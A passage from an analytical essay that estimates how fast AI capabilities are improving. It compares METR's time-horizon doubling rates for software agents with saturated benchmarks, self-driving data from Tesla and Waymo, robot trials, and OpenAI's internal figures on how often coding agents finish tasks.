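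By January 2026, Cotra was forecasting a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of that year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update with new, longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so the reported progress reached the upper end of Cotra's forecast before the year was over.

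The new rate fits the earlier measurements. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would take about 16 months to get from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 40 hours, a working week, in August 2026. Starting from the 12 hours estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gives the same month. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, getting from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours would have taken until late 2027.

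A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the 131 days for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024 in METR's January 2026 fits. The update therefore shows neither a slowdown nor further acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but on these figures that had not happened by November 2026.

The human times are the weak point, because some of them are estimated rather than measured. In the suite that METR used for its 2025 paper, about 24 of 170 tasks (14 per cent) had estimated times. Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29 per cent for the 228 tasks in the next version. Most of the times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal. Estimates are hard to avoid, since METR would otherwise have to pay several skilled people to spend a week or more on each task, and some of those people would fail.

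ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times are robust comes from the old suite, where most task times were measured. In the new suite, experts may overestimate long tasks more than short ones. If tasks rated at 40 hours really took 20, while the two-hour tasks were rated correctly, those 16 months would contain one doubling fewer, and the doubling time would be 4.6 months instead of 3.6. To bring it back to seven months, the 40-hour tasks would have to take only about nine hours. Errors of that size are possible for a single task but unlikely for the whole set, so software horizons have probably risen faster since 2025 than the long-run trend, even if the figure of 3.6 months is too precise.

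All of this concerns tasks with answers that a program can check. The same update found models weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

### Knowledge tests at their ceiling

Agentic software therefore has a fairly current rate. Knowledge and reasoning do not, because models have run out of questions to get wrong.

On GPQA Diamond in 2025, METR found that longer questions were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo, a fairly weak model by then, but that length hardly mattered for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The preliminary study had given Gemini a horizon of about 110 minutes on the test. That horizon is the question length at which the model's success curve crosses 50 per cent, which isn't informative when the curve is nearly flat. METR left out individual points of this kind. It also wondered whether errors in the answer key might explain some of the pattern, since a better model can't gain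 marks by knowing more science if the official answer is wrong.

METR suggested FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a future source of data because it had a much higher ceiling than other question-and-answer tests. By late 2026, AI had reached that ceiling too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and describes the test as saturated.

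The formula for time horizons shows how much information is lost at such scores. If a model gets 98 per cent on questions of roughly equal length, a slope of 0.6 implies a horizon about 90 times as long as a typical question. At 99 per cent, the horizon is about 200 times as long. On a hundred-question test, those scores differ by one answer, so a single careless mistake can more than halve the measured horizon. At 100 per cent, the formula gives an infinite horizon. No choice of slope makes it possible to estimate a doubling time from scores like these.

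The doubling times of two to six months for science and mathematics cover a period that ended around mid-2025, so comparing them with a 2026 figure for agents can't show which is improving faster now. The flat scores since then don't show a slowdown either. OpenAI reports that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but a handful of solved problems is too few to calculate a growth rate.

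Models can saturate agentic tests, not just tests of knowledge. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. That benchmark consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to discover by playing, so it is agentic by the definition used here. The model also has to learn during the task and choose subgoals without instructions, two components of agency that people often think AI lacks. The games are much shorter and simpler than a job, and success at them doesn't show that a model can learn a new role over several months.

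### Answers without written reasoning

Another way to compare agents with something less agentic is to test models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. *Think Fast*, published in June 2026, estimated that the time horizons of such models doubled about once a year. The doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days across task categories.

At those rates, a horizon becomes 1.9 to 2.8 times as long each year. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for agentic software implies about a tenfold increase per year. The argument that agency improves more slowly than other abilities predicts the opposite. Answering a question immediately doesn't require a sequence of actions or an environment that responds, yet this ability has improved much more slowly than work that involves both.

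The likely reason is that a model that answers immediately can do only a limited amount of computation first. If it writes out its reasoning, it can build on earlier steps and notice mistakes. An agent can also run its code and see the results. Developers have spent heavily on reinforcement learning that trains models to use these extra steps well. If the two kinds of horizon are roughly comparable, improved ability without the extra steps contributed about one doubling a year, and better use of the steps contributed most of the remaining two and a third.

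The two measurements may not be fully comparable, since they use different tasks and their curves may have different slopes. These differences could explain some of the gap, but a threefold difference in doubling time is large, and even the fastest category in *Think Fast* took more than twice as long to double as METR's software horizon.

The same result could also support the view that agents will slow down. On this view, the underlying model improves slowly, and training in step-by-step work has given agents a temporary boost. Ge and colleagues based their forecast of a plateau on a similar division between base ability and reasoning. If the boost runs out, the agentic horizon might double only about once a year, and growth could look subexponential during the change. But this would happen because rapid gains from reasoning and tool use had ended, which would affect difficult mathematics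 as well as agents.

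## Autonomous driving and other physical tasks

Driving is the usual example of slow progress in agency. It was the only domain in METR's comparison where the data came from everyday use instead of a benchmark. Each new version of a driving system is used on different roads and in different weather and traffic, so its results can change for reasons unrelated to the software.

### What the driving figures count

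The oldest measure is the mean distance between failures, or miles driven divided by the number of failures. When a person sits behind the wheel, a failure usually means a disengagement, in which the person takes over or the system hands back control. Nervous drivers take over more often than relaxed ones, so the figure depends partly on who is driving. It also depends on whether a company counts every disengagement or only those it thinks prevented an accident. METR notes that Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but finds it unclear how to interpret the claim.

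Crash rates are closer to what passengers care about, and they can be compared directly with those of human drivers. But they vary widely from place to place. According to Waymo, human drivers on the kinds of streets its cars use are involved in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If a fleet that drove exactly as well as humans started in San Francisco and then moved half its miles to Phoenix, its injury crash rate would fall by 35 per cent without any improvement in its driving.

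Crashes involving robotaxis and human drivers are also reported differently. Waymo must tell federal regulators about any contact that causes damage or injury, however slight, whereas most statistics on human drivers come from police reports. US regulators estimate that 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and 32 per cent of those that injure someone are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers with the correction, and about 74 per cent fewer without it.

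Companies also change what they publish. In June 2025 Waymo refocused its public safety page on the most severe kinds of crash. These matter most, but they are so rare that a trend is hard to see.

The last common measure is the number of paid trips with nobody at the wheel. Trips are easy to count and hard to fake, but a "driverless" car can still need human help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's remote staff had to help stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per hundred rides.

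### METR's Tesla series

METR applied the first of these measures to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and navigates while the owner supervises. The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines owner surveys with records from two independent apps. METR dropped software versions with few city or highway miles and weighted the two kinds of driving equally.

METR converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If a version averages 40 miles between disengagements, 20 in the city and 20 on highways, the city miles take 40 minutes and the highway miles take 20, so the car drives for an average of an hour before someone has to take over.

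That hour is not yet a 50 per cent time horizon. If failures are equally likely at every moment, the chance of driving for a time t without one is

p = e^(−t/M)

where M is the mean time between failures. Setting p to one half gives t = M × ln 2, or about 0.69 × M. The horizon in the example is therefore about 42 minutes. A passenger who wanted a 99 per cent chance of an undisturbed trip would have to get out after 36 seconds.

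METR found that this horizon was growing by around 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. The assumed speeds and the factor of 0.69 don't affect that rate, because they raise or lower every version's horizon in the same proportion.

METR has also published a shorter doubling time. Its July 2025 summary, which *jolting hypothesis confirmed* (2025) reproduces, gives a range of 2.5 to 17 months across nine benchmarks. The 17 months must be Tesla's if driving was the slowest domain, as it is in the full article. Preliminary figures from the same project showed a sixfold improvement in three years, or one doubling every 14 months. METR took its rates from a smoothed curve through noisy data, so differences of this size could easily come from measuring different stretches of the curve. A range of 14 to 20 months is a fairer summary than any single number, and even 14 months is more than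 three times METR's figure of about four months for software.

METR warns that owners may use FSD only where they expect it to work well. If their caution stayed constant, this would make the horizons too long without changing the doubling time. But people who come to trust a system tend to try it on harder roads, and the extra disengagements there would make progress look slower than it was. Progress could also look faster than it was if cautious newcomers joined the tracker later.

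METR's series ends in mid-2025. FSD should have improved by a factor of about 1.8 between July 2025 and December 2026 if its performance doubles every 20 months, and by a factor of 2.3 if it doubles every 14 months. It would be hard to distinguish these rates using volunteers' data, because a rainy winter or a new group of owners could produce an equally large difference. Tesla's robotaxi data doesn't replace the volunteers' data. When the service opened in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat, so its early trips aren't comparable with private owners' trips or Waymo's driverless ones.

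METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. When METR measures software or mathematics, it follows the best model available at each date. For driving, it had to follow Tesla because Waymo doesn't publish the disengagement data the method requires.

### Waymo's trips and miles

Waymo publishes plenty of other figures. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives Waymo's weekly rides for May 2023 and April 2025, and Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* gives them for May 2024 and March 2026. The investment research firm Sacra gives the latest figure, for 4 November 2026.

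| Date | Paid trips a week | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5.2 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4.7 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | Unknown |

Trips doubled every 6.6 months overall between May 2024 and March 2026. In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana described a path to a million trips a week that year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). The figure of "more than 500,000" could be out of date, but Waymo's growth in California had certainly slowed. Hubbard's data show about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, a record but only 50 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate trips take about 20 months to double.

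Waymo's driverless miles show a similar pattern. EVMagz reports a total of 96 million by June 2025, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by June 2026, so the total doubled about every eight months. A running total rises even if the fleet never grows, so the miles added each quarter are more informative. The total was 127 million in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and 170.7 million in December, according to Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026). The fleet therefore added about 31 million miles in the third quarter of 2025, 44 million in the fourth, and roughly 50 million in each of the next two. These totals leave out cities that Waymo opened recently, so they probably understate the latest growth. In October 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put Waymo's total at more than 300 million, as the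 Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 reported in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

A company can double its trips by doubling its fleet, without changing its code, so trip counts are not a sound measure of driving capability. They therefore can't establish that driving improved about as fast as software until April 2025, or that its progress then began to look subexponential. Sacra counts about 4,000 Waymo vehicles, or around 18 trips per car per day. At that rate, Waymo would need another 4,000 cars to reach a million trips a week. Hong reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 to pay for expansion and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

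Trips can also fall while the software stays the same or gets better. Waymo stopped using freeways in California for more than two months, until the end of July 2026. Over the third quarter, its rides in the state fell by 3 per cent while its miles rose by 18 per cent, because cars spent much more time driving without a passenger. Empty miles made up 47.9 per cent of the total. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were getting into position for new areas.

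Deployment mostly shows whether capability has passed a threshold. A robotaxi that needs a person at the wheel saves its owner nothing on wages. Once it is safe enough to drive alone, the company can expand as fast as money, permits and customers allow. Waymo's service grew from six cities in February 2026 to ten in March, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By the end of October it had reached 15. Driving in new cities takes some skill, but many of these have wide streets and mild winters, and the number of cities doesn't show how much the software had to improve to enter them.

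### Whether Waymo's driving is still improving

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The latest peer-reviewed study behind the company's safety page, which its researchers published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

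The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Its report *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and finds that Waymo's cars have 68 per cent fewer of them per mile. The rates between July 2021 and December 2024 were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

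The results vary widely between cities. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The whole study includes 64 driverless crashes, so the figures for single cities are rough. Waymo's own page, using data up to June 2026, shows 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results are compatible because the first includes minor crashes and the second doesn't, and because Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same parts of the city.

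Both studies show how good Waymo's driving is, but the argument about agency depends on how fast it is improving. Crash data are a poor measure of this because serious crashes are so rare. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were in three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. If the cars kept driving at the same standard, chance could easily produce as few as one such crash or as many as eight over the next 271 million miles. It would therefore be almost impossible to notice if the true rate halved.

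Ordinary injury crashes are common enough to count (Waymo has had about 183), but Waymo includes them regardless of who was at fault, and 88 of them were front-to-rear collisions. Its cars have had only 15 injury crashes at intersections instead of the expected 404, but their front-to-rear injury crashes are down by only 48 per cent. Even a perfect driver would sometimes be hit from behind at red lights, so the crash rate can't fall to zero and will flatten out as Waymo approaches the minimum, much as exam scores do near 100 per cent. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent in both Waymo's data up to March 2026 and its data up to June.

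Hubbard's Californian data also cover two kinds of event that are less rare, collisions of any severity and help from remote staff. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, collisions fell from 291 to 201 even though the cars drove further, so the rate per mile dropped by about 41 per cent. If that continued, the distance between collisions would double every four months. Over the same two quarters, remote staff helped cars at a constant rate of 4.9 times per thousand miles, or about once every 200 miles. The same cars on the same roads were therefore improving as fast as software agents if judged by collisions, but not at all if judged by remote help. Two quarters are too few to decide between these measures. The extra miles without passengers may also have been easier, though collisions per ride fell by 29 per cent too.

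For fully driverless cars, the closest equivalent to METR's Tesla series would be a long record of remote help. That record would have to be interpreted carefully, because a company can reduce the help it gives by hiring fewer helpers or by programming cars to wait longer before requesting it.

### The march of nines

In the interview with Patel, Karpathy describes his years at Tesla as a march of nines. A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, 99 per cent is two, and 99.9 per cent is three. He says each new nine takes about the same amount of work. An impressive demonstration may have only the first nine. This is how he explains the gap between his faultless Waymo ride around 2014 and a service the public could use.

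The gains in percentage points shrink, as on a nearly saturated benchmark, but each additional nine of reliability cuts the number of failures by a factor of ten. If a team puts in the same effort every year and each nine requires the same effort, each nine takes the same time and the distance between failures grows exponentially. So the march of nines describes steady exponential progress, though people often cite it as a reason to expect agents to slow down.

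A tenfold improvement takes 3.3 doublings, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. A 1,000-fold improvement takes three times as many, or just under ten. At 20 months per doubling, getting from one failure every 100 miles to one every 100,000 miles takes

9.97 × 20 months ≈ 199 months

or about sixteen and a half years. At 17 months per doubling it takes 14 years, and at the software rate of four months it takes three years and four months.

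Karpathy recalled that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in his roughly five years there. That is one doubling every six to nine months, at least 50% faster than the quickest of METR's estimates. METR's series mostly covers the years after he left, so the difference is weak evidence that progress slowed, as it would under subexponential growth. The evidence is weak because Karpathy was giving a loose impression and didn't say what he was counting.

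Equal cost per nine is also an assumption. Engineers fix the common problems first, and the remaining ones are rarer and more varied. If each nine cost twice as much as the last and budgets stayed flat, progress would be subexponential. Driving companies have partly offset this by increasing their budgets and fleets.

A product can take a long time to finish because it improves slowly or because it has to meet a high standard. Suppose that every 100 miles, a driving system makes a mistake that would injure someone. On the roads Waymo uses, human drivers have one injury crash in about 265,000 miles, so the system must become 2,650 times more reliable to match them, which takes 11.4 doublings. Even at the software rate of one doubling every four months, that would take about 46 months. A coding assistant that would be worth using if it failed a quarter as often needs only two doublings. At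 Tesla's rate of one doubling every 20 months, that would take 40 months, so the assistant would be ready before the car despite improving at a fifth of the speed.

Much of the contrast between chatbots and self-driving cars probably comes from how reliable each must be before people will use it. A chatbot is useful when it is right most of the time, because people can ignore a bad answer, but they would not ride in a car that drove correctly only most of the time. The dates when the two became products are therefore weak evidence of how fast either was improving.

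### Other reasons for a slow rate

The high safety standard the public demands can't explain METR's Tesla figure of 14 to 20 months, because that figure measures a rate of improvement, which doesn't depend on the standard. If the figure is roughly right, something else made Tesla's software improve more slowly than language models. A general weakness in agency is one possible cause, but there are at least five others.

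A driving model has to run on a small computer in the car and react almost at once, because a car at 60 miles an hour travels 27 metres in a second. Owners keep cars for years, so new software has to fit hardware that the manufacturer chose long before. Waymo's researchers have found that larger driving models with more training predict traffic better, which suggests that the limit on model size matters. Comparing disengagements in old and new Teslas that received their updates at the same time would be a good test of how much it matters.

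Rare events are another explanation, and one that fits the march of nines well. Waymo's fleet covered about 175 million miles in the year to June 2026. An event that happens once in ten million miles would have come up 17 or 18 times, and one ten times rarer only once or twice. A programming agent can practise an unusual bug thousands of times in an afternoon. Driving companies use simulations to practise rare events too, but someone has to think of an event before they can simulate it, and the simulated road users have to behave like real ones.

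Testing takes more miles as the software gets safer. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To be 95 per cent confident of beating that rate, a company would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash. To show that its cars were ten times safer than human drivers, it would need about 140 million. After every major software change, the company also has to judge how many of the earlier miles still count. The extra testing delays the release of safer versions and makes engineers wait longer to find out whether a change worked.

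Regulation affects deployment. California's regulator did not approve Waymo's expansion into Sacramento, San Diego and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles until August 2026, so the company couldn't have carried paying passengers there earlier, however well its cars drove. But regulation can't explain much of METR's result, because private owners were already free to use FSD on almost any American road.

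Tesla and Waymo build quite different systems. Tesla relies almost entirely on cameras. Waymo's latest design has 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, according to Rallies' *Alphabet Guides $180B CapEx After 31% EPS Gain*. That is 42 per cent fewer sensors than its predecessor. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Tesla chose to build a cheaper car that could drive anywhere under supervision, while Waymo accepted a higher price and a smaller area so that its cars could drive unsupervised.

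The difference in design is the main obstacle to generalising from METR's figure. Both systems pursue the same goal through the same kinds of action, so a limit on agency should hold both of them back. Yet Waymo's was carrying paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat years before the other stopped needing supervision. The rate of 14 to 20 months therefore describes one company's approach over about three years. Without a comparable series from Waymo, nobody can say whether driving as a whole has improved that slowly.

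The other explanations are harder to rank. Rare events and expensive testing are probably the strongest, because they would slow progress on any system that must almost never fail, including an AI that runs a power grid or prescribes drugs. They wouldn't apply to most office work, where mistakes are common, do little harm and are discovered quickly.

### Robots

If physical action were slow because of agency itself, robots should be improving slowly too. METR's comparison included one set of robot tasks, RLBench, in which a simulated arm does 18 tasks such as opening drawers. METR used the length of the demonstrations as the human completion times. It didn't single out a rate of improvement for RLBench, and robotics still has no equivalent of the series of measurements for software.

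The most recent evidence comes from single results. In November 2026 a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a success rate of 96 per cent and describes the work as a proof of concept. That is one failure in 25 attempts, or about 1.4 nines. If the robot handled one part a minute, somebody would have to step in more than twice an hour. Reducing failures to one in 1,000 attempts would take 5.3 doublings, which is nearly nine years at Tesla's doubling time of 20 months and less than two years at the software rate. A single result can't show which rate is closer to the robot's.

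Factories have some advantages over roads. The company controls the lighting, the layout and the parts, and a robot that drops something can usually pick it up again. If the demand for near-perfect reliability held driving back, factory robots should reach the market sooner after their first good demonstrations than self-driving cars did.

A different test is more informative about agency as a general ability. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about ten points either way.

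Companies developed these models mainly to write, reason and use computers. Such a model could succeed at physical tasks only if much of what it had learned elsewhere carried over, such as how to break a job into steps, notice that a step had failed and try again. That carryover fits Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability supports many kinds of task, better than it fits the idea that progress in physical tasks follows a separate, slower law.

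The transfer was only partial, since the best model still failed 39 times. A simulation is also more forgiving than a road or a factory floor, because nothing breaks when the robot falls over and objects behave more predictably. The result comes from a single date, so it gives no doubling time. If Artificial Analysis repeats the test with later models, the scores will show whether general-purpose models improve at controlling a body as quickly as they have at writing software. The ten tasks won't measure progress for long, because halving the failures twice would raise the score to about 90.

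## Agents on real work that is hard to check

Office work avoids most of the demands that probably slow progress in self-driving, but people often can't specify in advance what a good result is, or can't tell for months whether they have one. METR's software tasks come with a program that scores each attempt, and AI developers use similar programs to train their models. If agents improve quickly only where such a program exists, the software trend is a poor guide to how fast they will improve at most jobs.

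### Messy tasks and human reviewers

METR raised this worry when it first published its trend. Kwa and colleagues listed five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every task, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of opinion. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few of the tasks require it to use a limited resource well, few punish a single mistake, and little changes in the environment unless the agent changes it.

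They broke these differences down into 16 factors and scored each task that takes a person a minute or more by how many factors applied. Models succeeded less often on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But success rates rose about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half, so messiness did not clearly slow improvement.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR should have made the messier half of its tasks the main result. Those tasks are the closest to real work, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of them. This is a fair objection to METR's estimate of how capable models are. His other objections could also affect its estimate of how fast they improve. He identified 35 of the 46 task families in the main part of the suite, and found that 11 had published solutions and another 10 had published questions, which models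 may have seen in training. But when METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by only about three months' worth of progress.

A more serious limitation is that even METR's messier tasks were fairly tidy. None scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even if AI improves equally fast on METR's tidier and messier tasks, it may improve at a different rate on work that is messier still.

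In August 2025 METR tested whether work that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects and checked the results with tests that the projects' maintainers had written. The model passed 38 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 19 to 57. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand, and none was good enough to add to the project without further work. Code can pass the tests and still be badly documented or hard for other programmers to follow.

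If those 15 attempts were typical, the true share of usable work could still have been as high as 18 per cent. On METR's average slope of 0.6, the difference between 38 and 18 per cent is 1.7 doublings of task length. A horizon based on usable work would therefore have been at most about a third as long as one based on tests, or at least seven months behind if horizons double every four months. METR tested one model at one date, so the result is evidence of a shorter horizon but not of how fast that horizon grows.

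### What agents finish inside OpenAI

Records of agents' everyday work are now available too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finish tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated success rates for two task lengths, counting a task as a success only if the agent finished it without human help.

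| Estimated time for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

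OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, describes how the company made such estimates. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task turned out and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI then groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would have taken. It excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points that represent fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The company updated its method before the November report, so some of these details may have changed.

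Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could matter a lot. Those tasks are presumably the hardest to check, so the figures may exclude some of the work on which agents do worst. The remaining tasks are still much closer to ordinary work than benchmark tasks are, because researchers chose them for their own purposes and had no reason to make them easy to score.

By this measure, agents perform well below their benchmark results. They fail more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours. On METR's own tasks, recent models have reached a horizon of about a working week, roughly 18 times as long.

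Part of that difference may come from whose time METR and OpenAI each measure. METR's testers are new to a project and may take 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know the company's code, a two-hour task there could take one of METR's testers 10 to 36 hours. The agents would then lag by much less than the raw figures suggest. But employers will usually compare an agent with someone who knows the job, so the shorter horizon may be more useful to them.

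### The rate implied by OpenAI's figures

To compare OpenAI's figures with a doubling time, we can convert the success rates to log-odds, as in METR's formula. For tasks of two to four hours, the change is

ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.23/0.77) ≈ 1.05

METR's average slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, so this corresponds to

1.05 / 0.6 ≈ 1.75 doublings

March to October is seven months, which gives one doubling every four months. The same calculation for tasks of four to eight hours gives 2.1 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. METR's latest software trend, 3.6 months, is between these. On this reading, agents' performance on real work at OpenAI is far behind their benchmark scores but is improving about as fast.

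The calculation assumes that METR's slope applies to OpenAI's tasks, which can be checked against the table. The second group of tasks is one doubling longer than the first, so the drop in log-odds between them is an estimate of the slope. It was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. The average, 0.58, is almost the same as METR's slope.

We also have to assume that OpenAI used the same standards to judge success and estimate human times in both months, and that the tasks in each group stayed equally difficult. The last assumption is the weakest because, as OpenAI cautioned, researchers may have changed what they give to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

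If agents did only the two kinds of work mentioned above, and monitoring grew from 20 to 40 per cent of their tasks, overall success would rise from 36 to 47 per cent without any improvement in the agents. Something like this may have happened, because the September report found that monitoring was one of the fastest-growing uses of agents between January and August. If changes in the mix of tasks produced half of the rise from 23 to 46 per cent, the doubling time would be a little over seven months instead of four.

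Researchers may also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. The September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Longer tasks barely affect the comparison because they move into a different group, but a task can become harder without taking a person longer. OpenAI could separate these effects by having old and new models attempt the same sample of researchers' requests.

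Other figures in the November report are not evidence of a lower level or a lower rate. In October, after an elevenfold increase, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, but an agent can run for a long time without achieving much. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off while the use of agents rose sharply. The agents' extra work may have had little value, or researchers may have lacked the chips to run more experiments.

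### Naam's case that the gap is widening

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a very different conclusion from the same OpenAI report. He compares the 80 per cent horizon inside OpenAI, and a similar figure from Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model, with the horizons that benchmarks predict for the same models. He gets these predictions by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR-style horizons.

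The benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam also estimates that the leading model on 1 September had a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, would also put these internal horizons more than 100 times higher.

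Naam attributes the gap to automatic scoring, which requires clear-cut tasks. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. The 33-fold gap shows that horizons are shorter on real work, and the slow growth since June is the only evidence from real work that they also rise more slowly.

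It seems to conflict with a doubling time of four months, but both can follow from OpenAI's figures. The calculation above used the same slope for March and October. The results below instead come from drawing a separate curve through each month's two success rates, with the groups placed at their midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
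| Slope per doubling of task length | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50 per cent horizon still doubles about every five months, but the 80 per cent horizon barely moves and ends near Naam's 12 minutes. As METR has warned can happen, agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and kept the 80 per cent horizon low.

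Because the curve is so flat, small changes in the data move the 80 per cent horizon a lot. If agents had completed 31 per cent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35, the October curve would be steeper, the 80 per cent horizon would be 32 minutes, and its doubling time would be about five months. Agents would appear to have become reliable much faster because they did worse on long tasks. An 80 per cent horizon extrapolated from such a flat curve is therefore weak evidence of slow progress.

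Success rates on tasks that take people between 10 and 30 minutes would settle the question, because they would show directly the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. If those rates have hardly changed since the spring, Naam is right that reliability is improving slowly, even though agents are getting much better at longer tasks. Slow improvement in reliability would matter most to people who can't check an agent's results, because they need it to be nearly always right. A researcher who can quickly see whether an attempt worked would still benefit from the progress on longer tasks, since even an agent that succeeds half the time helps them a lot.

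### Replies to Naam

Naam's essay responds to three criticisms: that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, that the ECI may be the wrong measure, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. We can estimate roughly how much of the gap each could explain.

Benchmark designers try to make sure that every task has a solution, but researchers' requests may not have one. A researcher may give contradictory instructions, ask the agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or ask for work that depends on a file the agent has no permission to open. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. With a slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80 per cent horizon to a fifth of its length, but shortens the 50 per cent horizon by only a third. If more than 20 per cent of requests are impossible, no agent can have an 80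 per cent horizon.

Impossible tasks could therefore account for a large part of the 33-fold gap. But if their share of requests stays constant, they shorten the horizon by the same factor every month and leave the doubling time unchanged. They could explain a widening gap only if a larger share of researchers' requests became impossible over time.

The criticism of the ECI applies most strongly to the larger ratios. Converting the index into hours relies on the past relationship between the two measures, and the leading models are now near or beyond the longest tasks for which METR had good data. An 80 per cent horizon is typically about a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, so Naam's 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50 per cent horizon of more than three working weeks. METR's new results put recent models at about one week, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably about three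 times too high.

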